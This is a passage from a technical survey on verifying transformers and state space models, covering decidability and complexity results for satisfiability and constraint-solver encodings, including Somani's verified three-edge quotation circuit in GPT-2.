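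The weights in these proofs are designed by hand, and a trained model might never compute anything similar. There is some evidence that transformers can at least learn nonlinear counting. *The Counting Power of Transformers* also describes training softmax encoders without position embeddings to decide whether the number of b's in a sequence was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The best models were about 99% accurate on sequences of up to 500 tokens and 94 to 97% accurate on those of 501 to 1,000 tokens. The proof requires exact answers at every length, which is much more than these models achieved.

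### Models that write before they answer

The transformers discussed so far answer after a single pass, but a generator can first write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, if the chain can be arbitrarily long.

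Earlier proofs of this kind used hard attention to find the machine's current position on the tape, which is difficult with softmax. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues instead simulate a counter machine, which is as powerful as a Turing machine. It has a finite set of instructions and a few counters, which it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. If each generated token records one step of the machine, the value of every counter follows from its starting value and how often each kind of step has occurred, which attention can count.

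If masking is the transformer's only source of information about order, the result covers inputs whose symbols come in blocks in a fixed order, including inputs that repeat a single symbol. The counting programs used in the proof cannot recognise palindromes, for example. Relative position encodings, which adjust each attention score according to the two positions involved, extend the result to all inputs.

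For verification, this means that even a question about a single prompt can be undecidable. Running an acceptor once shows whether it accepts a given sequence. But for a generator that may write forever, deciding whether it will ever produce the accepting token is a form of the halting problem. The theorem implies that there is one fixed model for which no algorithm can answer this correctly for all the prompts a, aa, aaa and so on. Limiting the number of generated tokens makes the question decidable for any given prompt, because one can run the model until it reaches the limit.

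### What undecidability rules out

The theorems rule out any automatic method that is sound and complete for one of these whole classes, or for a larger class that contains it. The difficulty is proving that no counterexample exists. If an acceptor accepts some sequence that breaks a rule, a program that tries all sequences in order of length will eventually find it. If there is no such sequence, the program runs forever, and however long it has run, an untried sequence might still be a counterexample.

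Every sound verifier fails to prove some true properties in these classes, even if it is allowed to run forever on false ones. If a sound verifier could prove every true property, running it alongside the search for counterexamples would settle every case, because one of the two would always finish, and no algorithm can do that. Similarly, for any fixed set of true axioms whose proofs a program can list, some transformers accept no input, but no proof from those axioms shows this.

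A particular model may still be possible to verify. In the tiling example without bb in V, a few lines of reasoning showed that there is no solution, so the corresponding transformer accepts nothing. Someone who wants to verify a message filter needs a proof only for that filter. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every question about the behaviour of ordinary programs, yet engineers have proved important properties of particular compilers and operating systems.

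Sälzer and colleagues point out that their tiling theorem also leaves incomplete methods possible. For instance, a verifier might calculate an upper bound on the model's output over all inputs. If the bound is below the acceptance threshold, the model accepts no input. Otherwise, the verifier returns "not proved".

Restricting the class of transformers can make satisfiability decidable. It is decidable for unique hard attention without position embeddings, and for a single layer of average hard attention without them. Limiting the input length or fixing the number of bits also makes it decidable.

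Deployed models use a fixed number of bits, which Bergsträßer and colleagues call the setting most faithful to real hardware, and their context windows are finite. So the undecidability theorems do not apply to them directly. Testing every input could in principle verify such a model, but for GPT-2, which has a window of 1,024 tokens, this would take about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ runs.

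## Restrictions that make the question decidable, and their cost

Satisfiability becomes decidable if one limits the input length, fixes the number of bits, or uses unique hard attention without position embeddings. The known general methods for these classes take exponential or doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### A limit on the length

Suppose an engineer only needs to know whether a model T accepts some sequence of at most n tokens. The standard "guess and check" argument is to guess such a sequence w, run T on it, and see whether T(w) = 1. Any such w that T accepts is a certificate for the answer "yes". The check takes time polynomial in the size of T and the length of w, because each attention head computes one score for each pair of positions. For the key-value property, the check also runs the three-state automaton over w, which adds one step per token.

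The complexity class depends on the notation for n, the maximum sequence length in tokens. In unary notation, a limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 marks, so the problem statement is at least as long as the sequences it covers. Checking a certificate then takes polynomial time, and Sälzer and colleagues conclude that the problem is in NP. In binary notation, the same limit takes ten digits, and 41 digits are enough for a limit of about a trillion tokens. The certificate can then be exponentially longer than the problem statement, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. The notation doesn't change how long any particular search takes, only the length of the problem statement against which the running time is measured.

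Both bounds are tight for any class that contains the tiling transformers. A triangle with n rows can encode n steps of a computation, including one that involves guessing, because the list V can allow several different rows below the same one. Filling a triangle of limited height is therefore NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. Both results also hold for satisfiability, because a program can write out the tiling transformer for a given puzzle in polynomial time.

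NP is the relevant class for real models because a counterexample is short compared with the model. GPT-2 stores a separate learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its window, so its description is much longer than any input. Models that compute position vectors from a formula don't store them, but they still have far more weights than positions in their windows.

### A fixed number of bits

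Limiting message length does not help if the property has to hold for messages of any length. An alternative is to fix the number of bits used to store each number, which limits how far attention can count. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, a program that keeps adding 1 stops increasing at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back to 2,048.

The positive result by Sälzer and colleagues covers encoders without masking, with either softmax or average hard attention. All numbers have b bits, and the position vectors repeat with some period p, so positions i and i + p have the same vector. Both b and p count towards the size of the model. If such a model accepts any sequence, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the model's size. The proof removes parts of a long accepted sequence without changing the output.

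Two positions start with equal vectors if they hold the same token and are a multiple of the period p apart. Without masking, every position attends to the whole sequence, so positions with equal vectors get the same scores and weighted sums, and their vectors stay equal after every layer. With |Σ| tokens in the alphabet, a layer therefore contains at most |Σ| × p different vectors, however long the sequence is.

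For each of these vectors, a head adds up the denominator of the softmax formula and the coordinates of the weighted values. Suppose the machine adds from left to right. At any point in the sequence, the partial sums of all heads in all layers then take up at most

R = b × (D + 1) × L × H × |Σ| × p bits,

where D is the length of the vectors, L the number of layers and H the number of heads per layer. These bits have at most 2ᴿ possible values. In a long enough sequence, there must be two points with the same partial sums and the same place in the period. If one removes the tokens between them, the remaining tokens keep their position vectors and the sums end at the same totals.

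With hard attention, a removed stretch might contain the only vector with the highest score. To avoid this, we mark one position of each kind, along with the last position, and remove only stretches without marked positions. At most p × 2ᴿ tokens remain between neighbouring marks, so the total length is exponential in the size of the model. An algorithm can guess a sequence of this length and run the model on it, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. For the key-value property, the record at each point also includes the state of the automaton, which triples the number of possible records but does not change the complexity class.

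In principle, a search up to this length would prove a property for inputs of every length, but the bound is far too large for such a search to be practical. For one kind of position, one head's partial weighted sum consists of 64 numbers with 8 bits each, or 512 bits, so it has 2⁵¹² possible values, about 10¹⁵⁴. Even a toy model with the four tokens k, a, b and x, one layer, one head, vectors of four 8-bit numbers and no position information has R = 8 × 5 × 4 = 160, and 2¹⁶⁰ is about 10⁴⁸. A solver that finds no counterexample among sequences of up to seven tokens has proved the property only for those lengths, and this theorem gives no practical way to extend the proof to longer sequences.

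The order of addition also matters. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* gives the example of a small floating-point format in which (1 + 4) + 5 is 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8, because the format has no 9 and rounds it to 8. The paper therefore assumes that the machine always adds numbers in increasing order. The total then depends only on how often each number occurs, and occurrences beyond some limit k make no difference. This gives a much better bound for an encoder without masking or positions, because if it accepts any sequence, it accepts one with at most k copies of each token. Left-to-right addition has no such simple limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that, with left-to-right addition, softmax attention at fixed precision can recognise languages outside the class that theorists had derived for it. Graphics processors often split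 long sums into blocks, so a proof about a real chip would have to follow the order the chip uses.

Periodicity is also a strong assumption. The original transformer's position vectors combine sine waves of many different lengths, so the overall pattern repeats much later than any single wave, if at all. A bound exponential in the period p is of little use when p is very large.

### Hardness with arbitrary positions

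Sälzer and colleagues could not find a matching lower bound for periodic positions. The natural approach is to build a transformer that accepts only correct tilings with exactly n rows, where n is written in binary. This transformer must reject longer sequences, so it must distinguish a position just after the triangle from earlier ones. That seems to require a period p at least as long as the triangle. Since p counts towards the model's size, the transformer would be exponentially larger than the puzzle.

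With arbitrary position embeddings, the model can use position numbers and running sums, as in the undecidability proof. Two more tests enforce the height by checking that the last token is in row n and that no token has the position number directly after the triangle. Numbers too large for the format stay at its maximum, so this position number occurs at most once. About 6 log₂ n + 2 bits per number are enough. A triangle of about 1,000 rows has half a million tiles and needs 62 bits, and doubling the number of rows adds six more. Satisfiability for fixed-width transformers with arbitrary embeddings is therefore NEXPTIME-hard.

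The problem remains decidable because a position number with b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, after which it either starts again or stays at the maximum, so the embedding eventually repeats. But the period may now be as long as 2ᵇ, which is too long for the previous argument to show that the problem is in NEXPTIME.

### Unique hard attention

Bergsträßer and colleagues make the question decidable without limiting the input length or fixing the number of bits in advance. Their transformers use unique hard attention without position embeddings, and the weights can be any rational numbers.

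The numbers in such a model stay short because attention copies the vector of a single position. The scores only determine which position is copied and never become part of a later vector, so each layer adds a limited number of bits regardless of input length. Average hard attention, by contrast, produces fractions such as 1/n, which need more bits as n grows.

Since each coordinate has only finitely many possible values, one can write a temporal-logic formula for each layer and each possible vector v that is true exactly at the positions where the layer outputs v. Consider a layer in which each position attends to earlier ones and picks the latest in a tie. Let u be the vector at the current position and a the vector it copies. The formula for v is a long "or" over all pairs u and a that the layer combines into v. For each pair it contains

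is(u) ∧ [ lower S ( is(a) ∧ ¬P higher ) ]

Here is(u) and is(a) are formulas from the previous layer. "Lower" is true at positions whose vectors score lower than a, as seen from u, and "higher" at those that score higher. The bracket is true if some earlier position holds a, no position before it scores higher, and every position since then scores lower. The position that meets these conditions is the latest one with the highest score.

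With vectors of four 8-bit numbers, one layer has 2⁶⁴ pairs to consider. The formula for the whole model is exponentially long, whereas an earlier translation was doubly exponential. An algorithm can decide whether a temporal-logic formula is satisfiable using memory polynomial in the formula's length. Satisfiability for these transformers therefore takes at most exponential memory, which puts it in EXPSPACE. Checking whether two transformers are equivalent also takes at most exponential memory, by translating both and checking whether the formulas are equivalent. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete.

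### A small transformer that counts very far

The lower bound depends on counters. In an example with four-bit numbers, the transformer accepts only sequences of the form

0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # … # 1111 a₁₆ #

where each aᵢ is one of the letters a, b and c, and the only neighbouring pairs of letters allowed are ab, ba, bc and cb. Early layers copy the four preceding bits to each #. Another head then attends from each # to the most recent earlier one, and a feed-forward network checks that the number has increased by 1: reading from the right, every 1 turns into 0 up to the first 0, which turns into 1, and the other bits stay the same. A similar head finds the most recent letter and checks the pair. The model accepts 512 sequences, and each has 16 × 6 = 96 tokens. A 20-bit version needs only a few more copying steps and longer tests, but it accepts no sequence shorter than about 23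 million tokens.

If the counter can restart, the length of the shortest sequence becomes doubly exponential. Each pass from 0000 to 1111 is then a row of 16 cells, and the four bits give the column. To find the cell above, an attention head scores earlier cells by how many counter bits match. Every cell in the same column gets the highest score, and the tie-breaking rule picks the most recent one, which is in the previous row. The transformer can therefore compare neighbouring cells within a row and between rows.

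Suppose each cell also contains one bit, so a row spells out a 16-bit number, and the rules require each row to be one more than the row before. If the first row is all zeros and the last is all ones, the sequence has 65,536 rows of 96 tokens each, about 6.3 million tokens in total. With five counter bits instead of four, a row holds a 32-bit number, and the shortest accepted sequence has almost a trillion tokens. With N counter bits there are 2^(2ᴺ) rows, but the transformer's size is only polynomial in N. Bergsträßer and colleagues get the same growth by encoding a Turing machine that counts. The same encoding works for other machines with exponentially long tapes, which gives EXPSPACE-hardness.

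They call a formalism succinct if it can describe a language with a small object. They show that these transformers are exponentially more succinct than temporal logic and doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata. An automaton that accepts anything accepts some sequence with fewer tokens than it has states. An automaton equivalent to the small transformer with 16-cell rows therefore needs more than six million states, and one with five counter bits needs almost a trillion. This rules out converting the transformer to an automaton and combining it with the three-state automaton for the key-value rule. The combination would be easy to check, but the converted transformer may be far too large to write down.

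### What masking and tie-breaking change

If a fixed-width encoder accepts any sequence at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, whereas a transformer with unique hard attention may accept only sequences of doubly exponential length. The counter construction also works at fixed precision. The bounds differ because masking lets a layer contain more distinct vectors. Without masking, a layer of a fixed-width encoder with periodic positions has at most |Σ| × p distinct vectors. In the counter, masking lets each # attend to a different predecessor, so identical tokens acquire different vectors, and with N bits there can be exponentially many.

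Satisfiability is much easier for transformers with unique hard attention if they do not use masking, because equal tokens then have equal vectors in every layer. If ties go to the right, attention always reads the last occurrence of some token, so deleting all the earlier occurrences does not change the output. If ties go to the left, it is enough to keep the first occurrence of each token and the final position. A model that accepts at least one sequence therefore accepts one with at most |Σ| + 1 tokens, and satisfiability is in NP.

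Masking alone is also not enough to build the doubly exponential counter. Suppose every layer attends only to earlier positions but breaks ties to the left. Attention to an earlier # then always selects the first one in the sequence, so the model cannot compare each number with the one before it. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the temporal-logic formula for such a model needs only the operator P, "at some earlier position", and that satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. The same upper bound holds for the mirror image, in which positions attend only to later ones and ties go to the right. The EXPSPACE-hardness proof uses attention to earlier positions with ties going to the right, or its mirror image.

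The NEXPTIME upper bound for ties to the left follows from a bound on the length of the shortest accepted sequence. Suppose a sequence satisfies a formula whose only temporal operator is P. For each subformula P φ, we mark the first position where φ is true, and we also mark the last position in the sequence. We can delete every unmarked position and the formula will still hold, because the first position where each φ is true remains. The number of marked positions is at most the length of the formula plus one. The formula is exponentially long in the size of the transformer, so the shortest accepted sequence is at most exponentially long too.

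The argument extends to the key-value property, although P alone cannot express "immediately followed by". A counterexample needs only one faulty key, so we also mark that key and the token after it. These two tokens stay adjacent when other tokens are removed.

It also shows a drawback of this class, which is that a restriction that makes the property easier to verify can prevent a useful model from having it. Suppose the model accepts a correct message of the form kakaka…, with more keys than there are marks. Then at least one a before the end is unmarked, and deleting it leaves the model's decision unchanged. But a key now directly follows another key, so the model breaks the rule.

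None of these results exactly covers the combination of masking and softmax that most deployed language models use. At fixed width, one can still compare partial sums at different points, but masking requires separate partial sums for every vector that might occur later in the sequence. There are exponentially many such vectors, so the bound on the length of the shortest accepted sequence becomes doubly exponential. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct softmax transformers with fixed precision are. Bollig writes that general positive decidability results for transformers have yet to be explored, and the results so far cover fairly narrow classes.

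### State space models

Alsmann and Lange ask the same questions about state space models. In each layer, the state hₜ after token t depends only on the previous state and the current input xₜ:

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

Satisfiability is again undecidable with unlimited precision, and also when the number of bits grows logarithmically with the input length. If the input length is bounded and the bound is written in unary, the problem is NP-complete. The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether some of the columns of a matrix add up to a given vector. The input lists the chosen columns, the state adds them up, and the output network checks that the total equals the vector and that no column occurs twice.

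With L layers, d numbers per state and b bits per number, the complete state has L × d × b bits. If the state is the same at two points in an accepted sequence, one can remove everything between them and the model will still accept the sequence. This is the same idea as for transformers, except that the record is the model's own state, which does not depend on the alphabet size or on a period.

A verifier also needs much less memory, because it can guess the sequence one token at a time, update the state, and discard the token. A state of 64 numbers with 8 bits each fits into 64 bytes, although there may be up to 2⁵¹² states to search. Satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE if the bit width is constant or written in unary. If the width is written in binary, a short number can specify an exponentially large state, and the upper bound rises to EXPSPACE.

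For models whose gate depends on the current token, PSPACE is also a lower bound, even with only six bits. The proof translates temporal-logic formulas into state space models. One step is to remember the previous token, which takes a single number. Let x be 1 for a key and 0 for any other token, and let

hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ.

When the current token is not a key, h is between 1/4 and 1/3 if the previous token was a key, and at most 1/12 if it was not. These ranges stay separate after rounding, so a small network can tell whether the current token comes directly after a key. Other parts of the translation have to multiply the old state by a number that depends on the current token, which models with a constant gate cannot do. For these models, Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness when the bit width is part of the input, and it is open whether verifying them is easier.

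A state space model is not necessarily easier to verify than a transformer that does the same job, even though PSPACE is a lower class than EXPSPACE. Complexity is measured against the size of the model, and the recurrent model may have to be much larger. If a recurrent model with K bits of state accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most about 2ᴷ tokens. A recurrent model that accepts only what the doubly exponential counter accepts therefore needs about 2ᴺ bits of state. For N = 20 this is about a million bits, whereas the size of the transformer is polynomial in N.

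The table lists the complexity of satisfiability for each class. "Fixed" precision means b-bit arithmetic, where b counts towards the model's size unless the table specifies otherwise.

| Model class | Positions | Precision | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any class containing the tiling transformers | Running sums available | Exact | At most n, in unary | NP-complete |
| Any class containing the tiling transformers | Running sums available | Exact | At most n, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
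| Encoder without masking, softmax or average hard attention | Periodic | Fixed | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder without masking, softmax or average hard attention | Arbitrary | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention without masking | None | Fractions | Unlimited | In NP |
| Unique hard attention to earlier positions, ties to the left | Masking only | Fractions | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
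| Unique hard attention to earlier positions, ties to the right | Masking only | Fractions | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| State space model, gate depends on the token | None | Exact | At most n, in unary | NP-complete |
| State space model, gate depends on the token | None | Exact | At most n, in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| State space model, gate depends on the token | None | Fixed, width constant (at least 6) or in unary | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
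| State space model, gate depends on the token | None | Fixed, width in binary | Unlimited | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |
| State space model, constant gate | None | Fixed, width in unary | Unlimited | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

### Worst cases and trained models

The lower bounds all come from models designed to solve puzzles. A trained message filter probably contains no exponentially large counter, so it may be much easier to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might therefore be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such succinct solutions.

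Verifying feed-forward networks is NP-complete in the standard setting, yet researchers have spent a decade building tools that solve many practical instances, and these tools are compared in an annual competition. Verifying transformers with a limited input length is in the same complexity class, so the theory does not rule out similar progress.

However, a trained model may still be hard to verify even if nobody built a counter into it. To prove a property, a solver has to rule out every possible counterexample, which it can do quickly only if each reasoning step eliminates a great many candidates. No theorem guarantees that trained weights allow this. Alsmann and Lange see SMT encodings and incomplete methods as promising for state space models. Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers still largely out of reach of existing tools, and they pose practical verification of these models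 as a challenge to researchers in automated verification.

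## Encoding a small transformer for a constraint solver

In the constraints that describe a transformer on inputs of limited length, the tokens and every number computed from them are unknowns, while the trained weights are constants. Multiplying an unknown vector by a weight matrix therefore gives linear constraints, such as y = 0.3x₁ − 1.2x₂, which solvers handle very efficiently. Constraints from the transformer's nonlinear operations take more computation to solve.

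### What each part costs

In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so each score is a sum of products of two unknowns. The head then multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, which is also unknown. An acceptor without masking that reads seven tokens and has one head with vectors of length 4 has 49 scores with four products each, and the weighted values need another 196 products, for a total of 392. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads with vectors of length 64, and for a full window of 1,024 tokens the same count, with masking, gives about 9.7 billion. In the first layer, a table can replace the score calculations, because each position can hold only a limited number of different vectors. In later layers the vectors depend on many tokens, so the table would be far too large.

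Softmax adds exponentials, which are harder in principle. An algorithm exists that settles any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Whether one exists when exponentials are also allowed has been an open question since Alfred Tarski raised it in the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar et al., 2023) proves that verifying feed-forward networks with certain smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is decidable if and only if such an algorithm exists. The theorem does not cover attention, but softmax over two positions is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so attention probably poses similar difficulties. *Verisig* (2018) points out that verifying sigmoid networks becomes decidable if all constraints are relaxed by a small amount δ, but a solution to the relaxed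 constraints may not be a real counterexample.

Token inputs give only finitely many cases, and one can calculate the exponentials in each case as precisely as necessary, unless two scores are exactly equal. In practice, however, a solver cannot use simple algebra to eliminate many cases at once when the constraints contain exponentials.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, rescales a vector x of length H by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

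LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ, where σ = √( (1/H) Σ (xⱼ − μ)² + small constant )

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean and applying the learned numbers γ and β are linear operations, but dividing by σ is not, because σ depends on the input and computing it takes squares and a square root. Image classifiers often use batch normalisation, for which the mean and standard deviation are constants after training. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues could therefore write batch normalisation as a linear constraint in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks had weights and activations of only 1 and −1, so they could translate a whole network exactly into a Boolean formula, which they say had not been done before for a deep network. For one network with five fully connected layers, the solver either found a harmful change or proved that there was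 none for up to 95% of the images.

The last part that is hard for the solver to handle is GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's feed-forward networks. It multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than x. No finite combination of additions, multiplications and comparisons gives this probability exactly.

### Cheaper parts

One way to avoid these difficulties is to train or modify the model to use only operations a solver can handle. Somani does this for every part just described.

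For softmax, the replacement is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define as the closest point to the score vector s among all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1:

sparsemax(s) = the p that minimises Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ)², subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so pᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ). For the scores 2, 1.6 and 0.5, the threshold is 1.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. With only two scores, t and 0, the first weight is 0 if t is below −1, 1 if t is above 1, and (t + 1)/2 in between, so three straight lines replace softmax's sigmoid curve.

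To compute sparsemax, a program sorts the scores and works out τ. A solver does not need to sort. Exactly one τ makes the weights add up to 1, so one can declare τ as an unknown and require

pᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ) for every i, and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

These constraints are linear except for the choice between two cases in each maximum. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of scores, because any non-empty set of positions can be exactly the positions with positive weights. Seven scores give 127 possibilities.

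LeakyReLU replaces GELU. It leaves x unchanged if x is at least 0 and otherwise multiplies it by a small constant α. In Somani's training runs, a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax had a loss 0.063 higher than the baseline on web text. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so this increase means that the probability is about 6% lower on (geometric) average. Adding LeakyReLU did not measurably increase the loss.

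Normalisation can be removed after training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replace σ with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. Replacing it everywhere at once ruins the model, so they change one LayerNorm at a time and train a little after each change. The remaining operations are linear and can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. Compared with models that had the same extra training but kept their normalisation, loss on web text was 0.067 higher for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.025 higher for the largest. On a second dataset, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely confident and wrong on a very small number of sequences. A small difference in average loss on one dataset can therefore hide the rare failures that verification is meant to find. A proof about the modified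 model also does not carry over to the original.

Somani first tried BandNorm, a piecewise-linear normalisation, but it increased the loss much more than sparsemax did. Removing all 25 LayerNorms from the sparsemax model with Baroni and colleagues' method took 5,000 training steps and increased the loss by only 0.0087.

The products in attention remain, and Somani eliminates them by replacing whole attention patterns with short programs. Each program uses only the tokens and their positions to determine where a head attends, and is written in a small language of token tests, offsets and logical connectives. For the key-value rule, a suitable program would be "attend to the previous position". The attention weights are then constants for any given sequence, so the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

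In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) also replace attention heads with programs, but the programs only approximate the heads. A language model writes Python programs to imitate the attention patterns of existing heads, and the researchers keep the programs whose patterns overlap most with the real ones. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by at least 16% on average over three models. Somani accepts a program only if the circuit containing it makes the right decision on every input in the domain, though its attention pattern may differ from the original. Other researchers train models called Transformer Programs, which consist of discrete rules from the start.

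| Part of the model | Exact constraints | Replacement | Constraints afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key scores | Products of unknowns | Program head | None, since the pattern is fixed for each sequence |
| Attention weights | Exponentials, division | Sparsemax | Linear, two cases per score |
| Weighted values | Products of unknowns | Program head | Linear for each sequence |
| LayerNorm | Squares, square root, division | Fixed standard deviation | Linear |
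| GELU | Normal distribution function | LeakyReLU | Linear, two cases per unit |

### The nearest input with a different answer

Liao, Cheng and colleagues encoded sparsemax transformers exactly in *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), four years before Somani. Their models received ten measurements of a car's motion over one second, each with 14 numbers, and predicted whether the car was about to leave its lane. They wanted to find the smallest change to the measurements that would alter the predicted direction. They wrote this as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and the constraints may contain products of two unknowns. This let them keep the products in attention. They used a version of LayerNorm without the division.

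The transformer had one layer with two heads, and only the last of the ten measurements could change. The encoding still had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic ones, 400 involving operations such as maxima, and 2,500 unknowns that could be only 0 or 1. Most of these 0–1 unknowns probably come from sorting. Liao and colleagues encoded the sparsemax algorithm step by step, using a 10 × 10 table of 0–1 unknowns to sort ten scores and ten more to find which weights are positive. Two heads with ten rows of scores each would need 2,200 such unknowns.

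Tests of the encoding used five inputs, with a limit of about an hour per run. The plain version took 2,367 seconds on average, including runs that timed out. Two techniques reduced the average to 223 seconds, and the slowest run then took 644 seconds. The first technique calculates a range for each attention weight in advance. A weight is smallest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case. The second searches outwards from the original input in steps, because harmful changes are often small and a smaller region gives narrower ranges.

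The transformer was more accurate than a feed-forward network of similar size, but no more robust. On 60 inputs that both classified correctly, the transformer tolerated larger changes on 26, the feed-forward network did on 32, and they tied on two. A second comparison used five trained networks of each kind and 20 inputs per network. The feed-forward networks were robust to changes of up to 0.01 in all 100 cases, but the transformers were in only 69. These results come from one application with networks of about 1,600 neurons, so they are weak evidence about transformers in general.

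Later research has taken two approaches. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also looks for the largest change a transformer tolerates, but it refines approximate bounds. Somani instead keeps the constraints exact and changes the model.

### Four properties of a circuit

The properties concern a circuit C, whose connections Somani calls edges. Connections outside C contribute zero, and C∖e is the circuit without edge e. D is the domain, and d(C, x) is whichever of the task's two candidate tokens the circuit scores higher on input x. P is a short reference program that gives the correct answer, and R relates inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways. The model computes the scores from its final vector, r(x), and G(r) is the decision that vector leads to.

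| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Equivalence to the program | For all x in D: d(C, x) = P(x) |
| Invariance | For all x, x′ in D: if R(x, x′), then d(C, x) = d(C, x′) |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e there is an x in D with d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖e, x) |
| Robustness | For all x in D and all η with every abs(ηᵢ) ≤ ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) |

The first experiments used a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Its two tasks were to close a quotation with the matching mark and to close a bracket with the matching bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs, so running the circuit on all of them was enough to check equivalence, and Somani used the equivalence result mainly to test the encoding. The solver was more useful for checking robustness, which covers infinitely many vectors η. With ε = 0.01, all four properties held for a quotation circuit with three edges and a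 bracket circuit with six.

Verification was less successful on a second trained model of the same design. The verifier returned "unknown" on robustness for half of the inputs in each task, even at ε = 0.001. BandNorm is piecewise linear, and the proof works only if every permitted change keeps the vector within the same piece. No change was found that altered the decision, so the model may well have been robust. A model without normalisation has no such pieces in its last step, and the verifier proved it robust at every ε tested up to 0.01.

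Somani also counted the assertions, the individual constraints passed to the solver. A quotation circuit with five edges needed about 113,000 assertions per edge with BandNorm and about 66,000 without it, so the whole circuit took more than 300,000 even in a model with 8,000 parameters. With programs in place of the attention heads, the count was about 31,000 per edge. The circuit with programs had different edges, so only the counts per edge are comparable.

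### A circuit at the size of GPT-2

In the larger model, with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, Somani first looked for existing circuits that did the two tasks, choosing each circuit with one set of prompts and testing it once on new ones. Bracket circuits that were perfect on the first set got 247 of 256 new prompts right and, after a second selection with more prompts, 255 of 256. In a third round, with 512 new prompts, a quotation circuit with 17 edges failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but it had 340 edges and contained all 144 heads, so it hardly isolated a part of the model. Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference must be in how this particular model had learned them.

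A circuit that is right on 511 of 512 prompts fails verification because the remaining prompt is a counterexample. Somani therefore built a circuit that could pass, a version of the quotation circuit in which programs replace two attention heads. The domain is the 1,280 prompts from the third round, half for each kind of quotation mark.

This disturbed the model. Retraining restored the correct answers, but the programs were not responsible for them, since deleting both programs left the model's decisions unchanged. The original model already had another way of doing the task, which gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two heads deleted. Retraining had extended it to the other 24. Somani then retrained the model with all the weights frozen except the matrices through which the program heads read and write. Deleting the programs also removes everything this training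 changed, so the training cannot create a new way of doing the task without them. The resulting model was right on all 1,280 prompts.

One of the two program heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges:

embedding → first feed-forward network → program head → scores of the two quotation marks

All four properties hold for the circuit. Deleting any one of the edges makes it wrong on 640 prompts, which are all the prompts with one kind of mark.

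The verification took 66.61 seconds, and the solver's search took no measurable part of that. The tokens in each prompt are known, so the program's attention pattern is fixed, and computing with exact fractions gives the sign of the input to every LeakyReLU. The circuit then reduces to two fractions, and comparing them checks the decision. An earlier encoding that included all the intermediate unknowns took about 494 seconds to build for a single input, so building it for the whole domain would take about a week.

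For equivalence, invariance and edge necessity, this amounts to running every case in exact arithmetic. It would not scale to the key-value property when the domain is too large to list and the tokens are unknowns. A program head's pattern would then vary with the tokens, and the solver would have to consider many combinations of patterns and LeakyReLU signs.

Somani built and adjusted the circuit in order to verify it, so the proof does not explain how the original GPT-2 closes quotations. The circuit can fail outside the 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports a short artificial input on which it does. Somani has not yet repeated the construction for brackets.

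### The certified radius

Robustness is the property for which the domain cannot be listed, and without a final normalisation there is a simple formula for it. The score of token t is uₜ · r + bₜ, where r is the final vector and uₜ and bₜ are fixed weights. The margin of the chosen token y over a competitor t is the difference between their scores:

m = (u_y − uₜ) · r + (b_y − bₜ)

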